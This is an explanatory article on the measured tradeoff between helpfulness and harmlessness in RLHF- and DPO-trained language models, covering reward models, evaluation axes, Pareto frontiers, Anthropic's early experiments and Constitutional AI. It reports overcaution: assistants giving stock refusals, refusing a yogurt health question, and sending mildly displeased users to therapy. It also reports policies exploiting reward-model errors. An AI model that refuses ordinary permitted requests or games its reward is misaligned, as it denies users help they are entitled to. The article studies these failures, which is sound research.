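# The measured tradeoff between helpfulness and harmlessness in preference-trained language models

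## What does a helpfulness-harmlessness curve show?

A chat assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT begins as a language model that predicts text. Its developers then train it on judgements about which of two answers is better, which depend mostly on two qualities. Helpfulness is how well a response serves what the user asked for. Harmlessness, which many papers call safety, is how well a response avoids causing or assisting harm. A model could do no harm by refusing every message, but it would be useless, and if it obeyed every message it would help some people do damage.

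Researchers score models on helpfulness and harmlessness and plot one score against the other. Since the AI company Anthropic published its experiments in 2022, these plots have often sloped downward, meaning that higher scores on one quality go with lower scores on the other. This tradeoff may be inherent in the task, or it may result from how people train and score the models. How much a plot can show depends on where its points come from and what its axes measure.

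### From comparisons to a trained model

A helpfulness-harmlessness curve starts from preference data, in which each entry contains a prompt, two responses, and which response a person picked. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, the workers asked for ordinary help with text and chose the more helpful and honest response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response. The core dataset held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

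A reward model turns these choices into numbers. It is a language model with an extra output that gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single score, $r(x,y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

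where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even chance that a person prefers either response, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, and this pushes the chosen response's score above the other's. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

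Developers can train a reward model on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or a mixture. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models across all three types. The mixed models often did worse than models trained on a single type of comparison when tested on that type. The models were small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, but the result shows that some of the conflict arises in the reward model, before it is used to train an assistant.

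The assistant in training is the policy, the rule that gives each possible response a probability. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

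The second term penalizes the policy according to how far its probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers need some such constraint because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because an unconstrained policy can collapse into a few stock answers. Bai and colleagues observed the first problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and checked it with the other. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the one held out.

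Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels when one compares two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

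$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly.

Neither method has a built-in way to combine two aims. The common solution is a weighted sum, $w\, r_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\, r_{\text{harmless}}$, where someone has to choose $w$, or for DPO, a mixture of the two datasets in some proportion.

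### What the axes count

Anthropic's plots use Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. Raters talk to two models at once and pick the better response at each turn, and the researchers fit ratings to the resulting win rates. A model with a lead of $\Delta$ points should win a fraction $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$ of comparisons, which is 64% for a 100-point lead and 76% for a 200-point lead. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so a rating of 150 means nothing by itself.

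Elo scores depend on what raters believe they are judging. For *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic told raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The researchers say this instruction is why their helpful-only model and their helpful-and-harmless model had closer harmlessness scores than they otherwise would have.

A cheaper choice is to put reward-model scores on the axes, but such plots need careful reading because the scores can depend on which reward model is used. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) reports an example in which policies trained to favour harmlessness refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model used in training gave those refusals positive scores, while a second harmlessness reward model, not used in training, gave them negative scores.

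Other studies use win rates against the starting model. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the language model GPT-4o to judge both helpfulness and harmlessness this way. It is also common to use a different type of measure for each axis. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the share of harmless answers with a helpfulness win rate. Some researchers measure lost helpfulness as over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. *OR-Bench* (2024) provides 80,000 prompts for testing this. Researchers sometimes use accuracy on knowledge or reasoning benchmarks for the helpfulness axis, although this measures a model's ability more than how well it serves a user.

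Curves plotted on different axes cannot be compared directly, partly because their units differ. If a model's harmful answers fall from 2% to 1%, the share of harmless answers barely changes, but the same change is large on a log-odds scale. The same models can therefore produce a curve that looks steep on one scale and flat on the other.

Changing the judge or the set of prompts may change the order of the models, whereas rescaling an axis does not. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks, found that benchmark design substantially affected measured over-refusal, and that estimates of harmful compliance depended strongly on the judge when an output was borderline.

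The reward models used for scoring can themselves produce the curve's downward slope. Lee and colleagues took responses from a model not yet optimised for either aim and measured how often their helpfulness and harmlessness reward models put a pair of responses in the same order. On Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the two agreed 26% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When reward models disagree this much, a policy that improves on one score will usually get worse on the other, whatever the training method. For two reward models of summaries that ordered responses almost independently, with agreement near 44%, the same training produced almost no curve because the policies all had nearly the same pair of scores.

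### Three plots with one name

Papers call at least three different things a tradeoff curve.

One kind of curve plots snapshots from a single training run. In the main plot in *Constitutional AI*, each line follows a 52-billion-parameter model, and points further to the right come from later in training. Such a curve shows the path one optimiser took against one reward. Where it turns downward, more training of that kind improves helpfulness but worsens harmlessness, or the reverse. The downturn may reflect a real conflict between the two aims, or the policy may have begun to exploit errors in its reward model. The plot alone is not enough to tell which.

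Another plot compares models that differ only in the weight $w$. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, trained a separate model at each of six weights from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues instead trained one model to follow weights written into the prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"), then varied the weights in steps of 0.1. That took about 9 GPU-hours, compared with 102 for eleven separate RLHF runs. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, their model listed deer, ducks and elk at full weight on helpfulness. At equal weights it added advice about licences and local law, and at full weight on harmlessness it replied that it could not answer. This plot comes closest of the three to showing a tradeoff in the economist's sense, because only the relative weight on helpfulness and harmlessness changes.

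The last is a scatter plot of unrelated models, often products released by many companies. These models differ in size, data and general ability, and those differences can hide a tradeoff or make one appear where none exists. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) plotted 72 models by how often they carried out instructions they should have rejected and how often they refused benign ones. The two rates were not significantly correlated across the whole set. The correlation was −0.89 within the Claude family and −0.82 within Gemini, so versions with fewer violations tended to refuse more benign instructions. Each of these families had only seven models, and versions of a product differ in more than caution. Still, the lack of a correlation across all 72 models does not mean that any one developer avoided the tradeoff.

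### Dominance and the frontier

One model dominates another if it does at least as well on both scores and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that nothing else in the comparison dominates. Take four invented models, A to D, and then a newcomer, E:

| Model | Helpfulness Elo | Harmlessness Elo | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 150 | none |
| B | 60 | 120 | E |
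| C | 50 | 90 | B and E |
| D | 100 | 40 | none |
| E | 80 | 130 | none |

Without E, B dominates C, and the frontier consists of A, B and D. The curve gives no overall ranking of these three. Raters would prefer D to A for helpfulness in 64% of comparisons, but D scores 110 points lower on harmlessness, and whoever deploys the model has to decide whether the extra helpfulness justifies that loss. Adding E changes the frontier to A, E and D, because E beats B and C on both scores. A and D remain because A is more harmless than E and D is more helpful.

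E's leads over B in this example, 20 and 10 Elo points, mean that it wins only 53% and 51% of comparisons. Distinguishing the smaller lead from chance with the usual confidence would take nearly 5,000 comparisons, so a claim that one model dominates another by a few Elo points is worth checking against the error bars.

Sweeping the weights can also miss models on the frontier, a problem Lee and colleagues discuss. Suppose a sixth model, F, scored 40 and 135. No model in the table dominates F, but it lies below the straight line between A and E, so at every weight one of those two has a higher weighted sum. Training that maximises weighted sums would never produce F if A and E were available, and an inward dent in the frontier would show up as a gap between points.

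Researchers plot a measured frontier, the best pairs of scores among models that have been trained. The attainable frontier is the best that any training could reach for a given starting model, set of prompts and pair of scorers. Zhou and colleagues distinguish the two, calling the first an empirical front that approximates the second, and one of their experiments shows how they can differ. They took two existing reward models as the ground truth, relabelled 10,000 comparisons with them, and scored the results with the same two, so a mismatch between labels and scorers could not explain the results. Their own method, a version of DPO that adds the second reward as a margin, gave a frontier about level with that of weighted RLHF. Two simpler uses of DPO, averaging the parameters of two specialist models and mixing the two losses, gave worse frontiers on the same data. A researcher who had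 run only the simpler methods would have drawn a downward curve and might have mistaken it for the attainable frontier.

A measured frontier proves that some pairs of helpfulness and harmlessness scores are reachable, but it cannot rule out better pairs. This limit applies to all the evidence on the tradeoff.

### Two readings of the slope

On one reading, the tradeoff is fixed. The attainable frontier slopes down, well-trained models are already close to it, and changing the method only moves a model along the curve. Huang and colleagues describe most earlier work this way, as compromise along a "fixed Pareto frontier", before arguing that their own method gets past it. On the other reading, the slope comes from training and measurement. Poor labels, narrow prompts or rewards that favor refusals keep models well short of what they could attain, so some changes should raise both scores at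 once.

Huang and colleagues started with a model that gave harmless answers 46.7% of the time and had a helpfulness win rate of 50% by construction. DPO on safety data alone raised the harmless rate to 90.4% but lowered the win rate to 35.9%. DPO on helpfulness data alone lowered the harmless rate to 30.0% and raised the win rate to 68.3%. These three results look like movement along a fixed curve. The researchers then trained on both aims together, building preference pairs from 16 sampled responses per prompt, and reached a harmless rate of 99.5% and a win rate of 54.4%. This model beat the starting model and the safety-only model on both measures, but it was less helpful than the helpfulness-only model. Drawing 64 samples per prompt instead of 16 did not improve helpfulness further, which the researchers attributed to the prompts.

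A single joint gain like this is consistent with a fixed tradeoff, because a model inside the frontier can improve on both scores even if models on the frontier cannot. Stronger evidence against a fixed tradeoff would be successive new methods that each beat the best earlier models on both scores, with the starting model, test prompts and scorers unchanged. If the tradeoff is fixed, these gains should shrink and stop while the curve still slopes. If training caused the slope, the curve should keep moving outward and flatten as the labels, prompts and rewards improve.

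The two readings can also both be right, about different requests. Better training can teach a model to answer the yogurt question without increasing harm. But a worried parent and a poisoner may use the same words to ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, and a full answer helps both.

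## What did the first experiments find?

Bai and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had measured the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. They looked for it in reward models and then in the assistants they trained against them. The conflict shrank as the reward models grew, but it persisted in the assistants, even the largest, partly because assistants easily learn to refuse requests.

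### The data and the models

The first of three batches was the core dataset of about 86,000 comparisons, split almost evenly between the two aims. For the second, the assistant wrote several answers to each message, usually 16, and a reward model chose which ones the workers saw. This added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harmlessness ones. The last batch came from assistants that RLHF had already improved, and added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none for harmlessness. Helpfulness comparisons therefore make up about 73% of the full dataset, which matters for later studies that trained on all of it.

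The researchers did not define harm for the workers. They found that workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on the better response only about 63% of the time. Labels this noisy keep any reward model's accuracy low. A formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their helpfulness results gives an accuracy of 72% for a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

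They trained reward models at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. They trained every model first to predict text, then on comparisons built from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, and finally on the workers' choices, for a single pass.

### Worse than guessing

To see how helpfulness and harmlessness data interact, the researchers trained reward models on eleven mixtures of the two, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. Each mixture contained 42,000 comparisons, so none had an advantage from extra data. The researchers then tested every model on held-out comparisons of both kinds.

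Reward models trained on only one kind of data scored far below 50% on the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would guess, and would match the workers on half the pairs. A model that does much worse has learned something that predicts the workers' choices quite well, but with the wrong sign. For example, if a model matched the workers on 30% of pairs (an invented figure), reversing all its choices would match them on 70%.

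The likely cause is compliance with the user's request, which workers usually preferred in the helpfulness data but usually rejected in the harmlessness data, where the user is trying to provoke something bad. A model trained only on helpfulness data gives compliance a high score everywhere, including where workers marked it as harmful.

This is weaker evidence for a fixed tradeoff than it first appears. A reward model takes the prompt as input along with the response, so it can score compliance highly for an ordinary request and poorly for a harmful one. Each single-aim model's training data included no cases where its rule fails. Models trained on a mixture learned to reward help with ordinary requests and polite refusal of harmful ones.

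When Bai and colleagues combined their data with comparisons of summaries, large reward models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. The difficulty therefore seems to be particular to helpfulness and harmlessness rather than a general effect of mixing datasets.

Later results on the same dataset vary in how strong the reversal is. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) reports that a reward model trained only on harmlessness data matched 49.5% of helpfulness choices, about the rate expected from guessing. Tanwar and Atanasova tested their models on outside benchmarks and found stronger reversals. Their harmlessness-only models picked the better answer in 16% to 18% of pairs on two tests of ordinary instruction following. Their helpfulness-only models preferred a refusal to a dangerous answer in 0.2% of cases. The test pairs and base models differ between these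 studies, and it is not clear which difference matters most.

### What mixing does to the scores

A mixed dataset leaves out the instruction that each worker was following. *Distributional Preference Learning* calls such missing information hidden context. It proves that when context is hidden, standard training produces a model that ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives.

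Suppose a frank answer beats 90% of alternatives when workers judge helpfulness and 20% when they judge harmlessness. If the two kinds of comparison are mixed evenly and the prompt doesn't show which aim applies, the answer wins 55% of the time on average. The model then gives it a middling score, which is wrong for both groups of workers. If the prompt does show which aim applies, the model can score the two cases separately and avoid this error.

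In practice the prompt seems to give only part of the answer. The same paper estimates how much of the variation in preferences the text can explain, using a model that outputs a range of scores instead of a single score. The estimate was 89% for helpfulness data, 77% for harmlessness data and 53% for the two combined.

The paper also found that a model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness did worse at each than a model trained for that one alone. The helpfulness-only model matched 72.6% of helpfulness choices, and the combined model matched 68.2%. On prompts designed to trick an assistant into harmful answers, the harmlessness-only model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the combined model.

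The researchers recovered some of this loss without new data. When they lowered the score of any response whose range was wide, one version of their model preferred the harmful answer 13.4% of the time, down from 32.1%, and its helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%.

### Why larger reward models coped better

Bai and colleagues suggest that a mixed reward model first identifies the type of request and then applies the matching standard. If so, a model that is better at recognising harmful requests should lose less accuracy from mixing, and their results fit this. Larger models scored higher on both kinds of comparison at once. Their accuracy also changed little across the middle of the mixture range, while the accuracy of small models peaked there and fell on either side.

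A separate experiment supports the same explanation. The researchers tried to detect harmful prompts by measuring how far a language model's internal activations for each prompt lay from those for typical helpfulness prompts. Larger models separated the two kinds better. Given ten harmful examples, a detector built on the 52-billion-parameter model ranked a harmful prompt as more suspicious than a helpful one about 94% of the time, compared with 86% for the 13-million-parameter model.

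The researchers then kept the data fixed and changed how much each aim counted. They trained on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{help}} + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$$

with $\lambda$ set to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10. Average accuracy over the two aims was better at 2 or 3 than at 1. The first two batches of data contain a little over twice as many helpfulness comparisons as harmlessness ones, so a weight in that range roughly evens out their influence.

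Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 cut helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model. If these are percentage points, as seems likely, the small model's drop was about a third of the gap between chance accuracy and the best accuracy that such noisy labels allow.

This is good evidence that a large reward model can tolerate a badly chosen weight. We would also expect this result if part of the conflict comes from limited capacity, since a small network may not have room for two standards and a way to choose between them. But the sweep covered only reward models, and a policy trained against an accurate one can still turn out too cautious.

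Another problem with the test is that each accuracy comes from one of two collections that have little in common. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the dataset and sorted its conversations by topic. The helpfulness half covered topics such as cooking, history and holidays, and the harmlessness half covered digital piracy, relationships and alcohol, among others. The only topic the halves shared consisted of general vocabulary for talking to an assistant.

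A large reward model could therefore do well on both halves by recognising which half a conversation came from, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. But the words "Muslim" and "Jewish", for example, appear more often in the harmlessness half, so a model that relies on topic may treat a harmless question about Jewish holidays as suspect. Chehbouni and colleagues found that training on this data can make models more overcautious for some demographic groups than for others. The test is also of little use for requests that a worried parent and a poisoner would word the same way.

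### From reward models to assistants

Bai and colleagues trained some assistants only for helpfulness and others for both helpfulness and harmlessness, then asked crowdworkers to compare them. The helpful-only assistants were far easier to provoke into harmful answers. The assistants trained for both aims were much less harmful and still very helpful, but workers judging only helpfulness preferred the helpful-only assistants. This was the original form of the tradeoff, and it appeared at 52 billion parameters, the size at which the reward models had performed best on mixed data.

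One result in the same paper went in the opposite direction. The researchers hired professional writers to produce exemplary conversations, and crowdworkers compared the writers' replies with those of the two best assistants. The workers preferred the replies of the assistant trained for both aims to the writers' 56% of the time, and those of the helpful-only assistant 51% of the time, a difference of about 35 Elo points.

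The researchers thought the reversal came from the writers' prompts, which differed from what crowdworkers usually typed and included many easy questions. They kept their original ranking and drew the writers' score as a wide band. The gap between 56% and 51% is small, but it suggests that how much helpfulness a model loses through harmlessness training depends on what people ask, and that the loss may be close to zero on easy requests.

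The researchers also worked out why some of their assistants had become so cautious. Earlier in the project, many assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They might recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure.

To find the cause, the researchers tracked a 52-billion-parameter policy's reward separately on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They compared these rewards with the scores that the same reward model gave to the responses in its own training data. On helpfulness prompts, the policy's scores fell within the normal range of that data. On harmlessness prompts, they fell in the upper tail, where the reward model had few examples to learn from. The researchers described the policy as over-optimized for harmlessness and probably still under-optimized for helpfulness.

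Harmlessness is easier to learn than helpfulness. A policy can earn a very good harmlessness score by recognising a suspicious prompt and giving a stock refusal, but to earn a good helpfulness score it has to answer questions about cooking, law and programming well. A policy trained on both aims at once will therefore tend to learn harmlessness early. After that, it can still raise its harmlessness reward by refusing more firmly and in more cases, because the reward model has little data at the high end of the scale from which to learn to penalise this. The labelling made the problem worse. Workers had marked the more harmful response in each pair, so the data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request.

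Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during RLHF partly made up for the policy's weaker helpfulness, without requiring changes to the reward model.

For the final assistants, the researchers checked how often the policy gave higher probability to the response that workers had judged better. On the harmlessness comparisons, this figure did not seem to improve during training, and they suspected that the large share of helpfulness prompts was the reason. Adding helpfulness prompts may therefore have traded some harmlessness for helpfulness instead of improving the tradeoff itself.

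The experiment shows that some of the tradeoff in these assistants was over-optimization, since a policy that sends mildly annoyed users to therapy is less helpful without preventing any harm. It is hard to say how much, because Bai and colleagues did not train a series of assistants at different weights, as they had done with reward models, and so had no frontier of assistants to compare. They thought that the conflict is real and that caution may reduce performance "on the margin".

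### Inside small reward models

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, cites the tradeoff between helpfulness and safety as the reason for training a separate reward model for each. Tanwar and Atanasova instead studied what happens inside a single reward model that has to learn both.

The researchers trained 54 reward models on data from Anthropic's dataset. They used three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and trained each on every type of data with three random seeds. They tested the models on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks, 17 for helpfulness and 8 for harmlessness.

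Their summary measure is retention. Let $C_H$ and $C_S$ be the test items that the helpfulness-only and harmlessness-only models get right, and $C_{HS}$ the items that the mixed model gets right. Then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}$$

Average retention was 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed training keeps simple behaviours, such as refusing offensive requests (0.87), and loses subtler ones.

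These averages make the loss from mixing look larger than it is, because the denominator counts every item that either specialist got right, and no single specialist got them all. If all three models guessed at random on pairs, at least one specialist would be right on 75% of the items, and the mixed model would be counted as retaining half of those. When the specialists disagree on nearly every item, as they often did here, one or the other is right on almost the whole test, so retention is close to the mixed model's accuracy. The mixed model scored 50.5% on helpfulness tasks, where the helpfulness-only models averaged about 51%, and 61.0% on harmlessness tasks, where the harmlessness-only models averaged about 71%. Mixing therefore barely lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks but lowered it by about 10 points on harmlessness tasks.

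Some of the lowest retention figures probably arise because the test happens to favor the harmlessness-only models. On one set of trick questions, where the more impressive answer is wrong, these models scored 65%, the helpfulness-only models 23% and the mixed models 22%. The harmlessness-only models also scored below 20% on two ordinary instruction-following tests, which suggests that they tend to prefer the less impressive answer, and on trick questions that answer is correct. It therefore seems unfair to count the mixed models' lower score as a lost skill. Tanwar and Atanasova interpret the result differently, as a sign that harmlessness training makes a reward model harder to fool.

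Retention also doesn't measure the main benefit of mixing, which is that only the mixed models could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones to any useful degree. XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that merely sound alarming. The harmlessness-only models nearly always preferred refusals, scoring 99% on the harmful prompts and 6% on the harmless ones. The helpfulness-only models nearly always preferred answers, scoring 12% and 91%, so both types averaged close to 50%. The mixed models scored 86% and 64%, an average of 75%.

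### Neurons that serve both aims

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the neurons behind these behaviours. For each specialist, they zeroed the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on its own kind of data. In the harmlessness-only models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness-only models, it lowered helpfulness accuracy by about 7 points and raised harmlessness accuracy by about 5. They infer that these neurons support one aim and suppress the other.

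Removing these neurons did more damage than removing randomly chosen ones, so they clearly matter. The claim about suppression is less certain. On nearly every task with two options, removing the neurons moved accuracy towards 50%, whether it started above or below. General damage to the scores would have the same effect, since a specialist that starts far below chance on the opposing aim will "improve" if its verdicts become more random.

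The two specialists shared about half of their important neurons, measured as the overlap divided by the combined set. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. Removing the shared neurons from the mixed models lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while removing the neurons specific to either aim lowered them by at most 1.2 points. The shared group is about twice as large as either of the others, which explains some of this difference but probably not all of it.

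The best evidence of conflict comes from an experiment in which the researchers copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They recorded whether the two changes moved accuracy in the same direction (+1) or in opposite directions (−1). The average was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, which is close to no pattern. So the specialists use some of the same neurons in incompatible ways, at least on tasks that involve refusals.

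A mixed model can still avoid a compromise because a neuron's activation depends on the prompt. The same neuron can have high activation for a request to bake a cake and low activation for a request to build a bomb. Sharing a neuron forces a compromise only when the model cannot tell the two kinds of request apart. Small models have more trouble doing this, as Bai and colleagues also suggested.

Mixing also weakened the scores, which were closer to zero than a specialist's even when the mixed model ranked a pair correctly. Bai and colleagues had seen a milder version of this effect in their larger reward models, which were slightly underconfident when trained on both kinds of data. One would expect both results if training averages over an aim that the model can only partly infer.

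### Can small models speak for large ones?

Tanwar and Atanasova's own figures give reason for caution. The table compares the specialists with the mixed model at each size. The held-out column uses comparisons from Anthropic's dataset and averages the two specialists. The other columns use the benchmark tasks and the matching specialist.

| Model | Held-out accuracy: specialists → mixed | Harmlessness tasks: specialist → mixed | Helpfulness tasks: specialist → mixed |
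|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 69.7 → 64.9 | 70.5 → 57.3 | 47.9 → 46.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.7 → 68.2 | 71.0 → 61.9 | 49.9 → 50.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.6 → 64.7 | 70.5 → 58.9 | 48.1 → 46.2 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.5 → 64.4 | 69.3 → 50.7 | 50.9 → 50.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.5 → 68.5 | 71.1 → 62.8 | 52.8 → 51.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.1 → 73.2 | 72.5 → 72.1 | 58.3 → 57.8 |

Nearly all the loss from mixing is on harmlessness tasks, perhaps because harmlessness comparisons make up only about a quarter of the training data. In the SmolLM2 family, this loss falls from 18.6 points to 8.3 and then to 0.4 as the models get larger. GPT-2 shows no steady trend, although the results for its largest version varied widely between seeds. Bai and colleagues also found that the loss shrinks with size, in a different family of models and over a much wider range of sizes.

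Despite the near-tie at 1.7 billion parameters, the models differed widely on some kinds of prompt. The mixed model preferred the refusal on 69% of dangerous requests, compared with nearly 100% for the harmlessness-only model. The mixed model made up the loss on harmless prompts that sound alarming, where it preferred an answer 68% of the time, compared with 4% for the harmlessness-only model and 96% for the helpfulness-only model. A perfect judge would match the better specialist on both kinds of prompt, but the mixed model fell about 30 points short on each.

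So the 54 models help show how the conflict can arise, but they probably exaggerate its size in larger models. Bai and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2022, after RLHF lowered general benchmark scores in their small models and raised them in their large ones. They wrote that extrapolating naively from work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

The finding about shared neurons has some support in larger models. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues used DPO to train 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma on the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data. They identified the roughly 20,000 neurons (3% to 6% of the total) whose activations had changed most. Copying those activations into the model as it was before safety training recovered over 90% of the trained model's safety performance. The neurons that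 mattered for helpfulness overlapped substantially with these, while those for other abilities such as reasoning were distinct. Setting the shared neurons to their helpfulness activations made the models less safe, and setting them to their safety activations made the models less helpful. Chen and colleagues studied assistants rather than reward models, so they did not directly repeat the later experiment, but their results show that the overlap is not limited to very small networks.

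There is less evidence on whether strong reward models still face the conflict. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, ranked its ten best models separately on each aim and found that those near the top for helpfulness tended to rank lower for harmlessness, and vice versa. Choosing models for high overall performance tends to produce this pattern by itself, because a model that is weak on one aim makes the top ten only if it is strong on the other. The result therefore may not mean that the old tradeoff persists in these much better models.

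## How much came from the way people labelled the data?

Bai and colleagues traced some of their assistants' excessive caution to one of their own labelling decisions. Red-teamers, the workers who tried to provoke bad behaviour, had picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data rarely showed a good reply to a harmful request. Eight months later, Anthropic replaced these labels with labels from a language model and trained assistants that were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. But the company had also changed its instructions to raters, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from better labels.

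### What the red-teamers picked

In the labelling interface, the response a worker picked became the assistant's next turn. A worker who wanted help with a letter, for example, picked the better draft and continued from it, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve. Red-teamers picked the worse response and pushed further, so their conversations tended to deteriorate. The researchers wanted workers to be free to exploit the model's weaknesses, partly because they were studying such attacks in a separate project.

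A worker who marks the worse of two responses also identifies the better one, so a single comparison loses no information. The problem arose in later turns of red-teaming conversations, because both new candidates continued from the worse of the previous two answers. A typical conversation contained about four comparisons, so most of the data came from exchanges that had already started badly. Bai and colleagues write that, beyond the first turn, their models never learned what a sophisticated response to a harmful query might be like.

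The workers' instructions also favoured evasive responses. Red-teamers judged only how harmful a reply was, and "I can't answer that" is harmless. A reply that explains the danger and suggests an alternative can at best tie with that refusal, and it may lose if the worker objects to anything in it. The labels therefore gave the reward model little basis for scoring a thoughtful reply above a stock refusal.

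The researchers wanted the assistant to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps trying to talk the user out of it. To teach this, they planned to have workers choose the best available response, and they recommended that other developers do the same. They already knew this could be difficult because some workers in early versions of the task found it confusing to try to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful response, which often led to errors in the data.

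### Constitutional AI, step by step

Bai and colleagues used no human labels for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022. Instead, they conveyed people's views about harm through a list of short written principles, the "constitution", and a few worked examples.

The method starts with an assistant trained with RLHF only to be helpful. The researchers gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, of which crowdworkers wrote 42,496 and a language model wrote the rest. In one example, a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then asked the model to criticise its own answer, and it replied that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When asked to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, it advised against hacking and warned of legal trouble.

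They ran four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt, drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. Some principles concern harm in general, while others concern a particular problem such as sexism or advice on committing crimes. With large models, asking for a revision directly, without a critique first, worked almost as well.

The researchers then used supervised training to teach a pretrained model to imitate the revised answers from all four rounds. To preserve helpfulness, they also included the helpful-only assistant's answers to 135,296 ordinary prompts. This stage matters because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model sometimes produces, and after supervised training the model already tended to explain its refusals.

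This model then wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. Another language model, the feedback model, read both along with a principle and answered a multiple-choice question about which was better. The principles came from a second list of 16. One was to choose the less harmful response but avoid any that were "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", a warning the red-teamers had not received.

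The feedback model's label is a probability. If it gives response A a probability $p$ of being better, the reward model's loss on that pair is

$$-\,p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) \;-\; (1-p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

which is lowest when $r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In one variant, the feedback model reasoned in writing before it answered, a technique called chain-of-thought. Its probabilities were then nearly always close to 0 or 1, and assistants trained on them learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A label of 60% asks for a score difference of only 0.41 points, compared with 4.6 points for a label of 99%.

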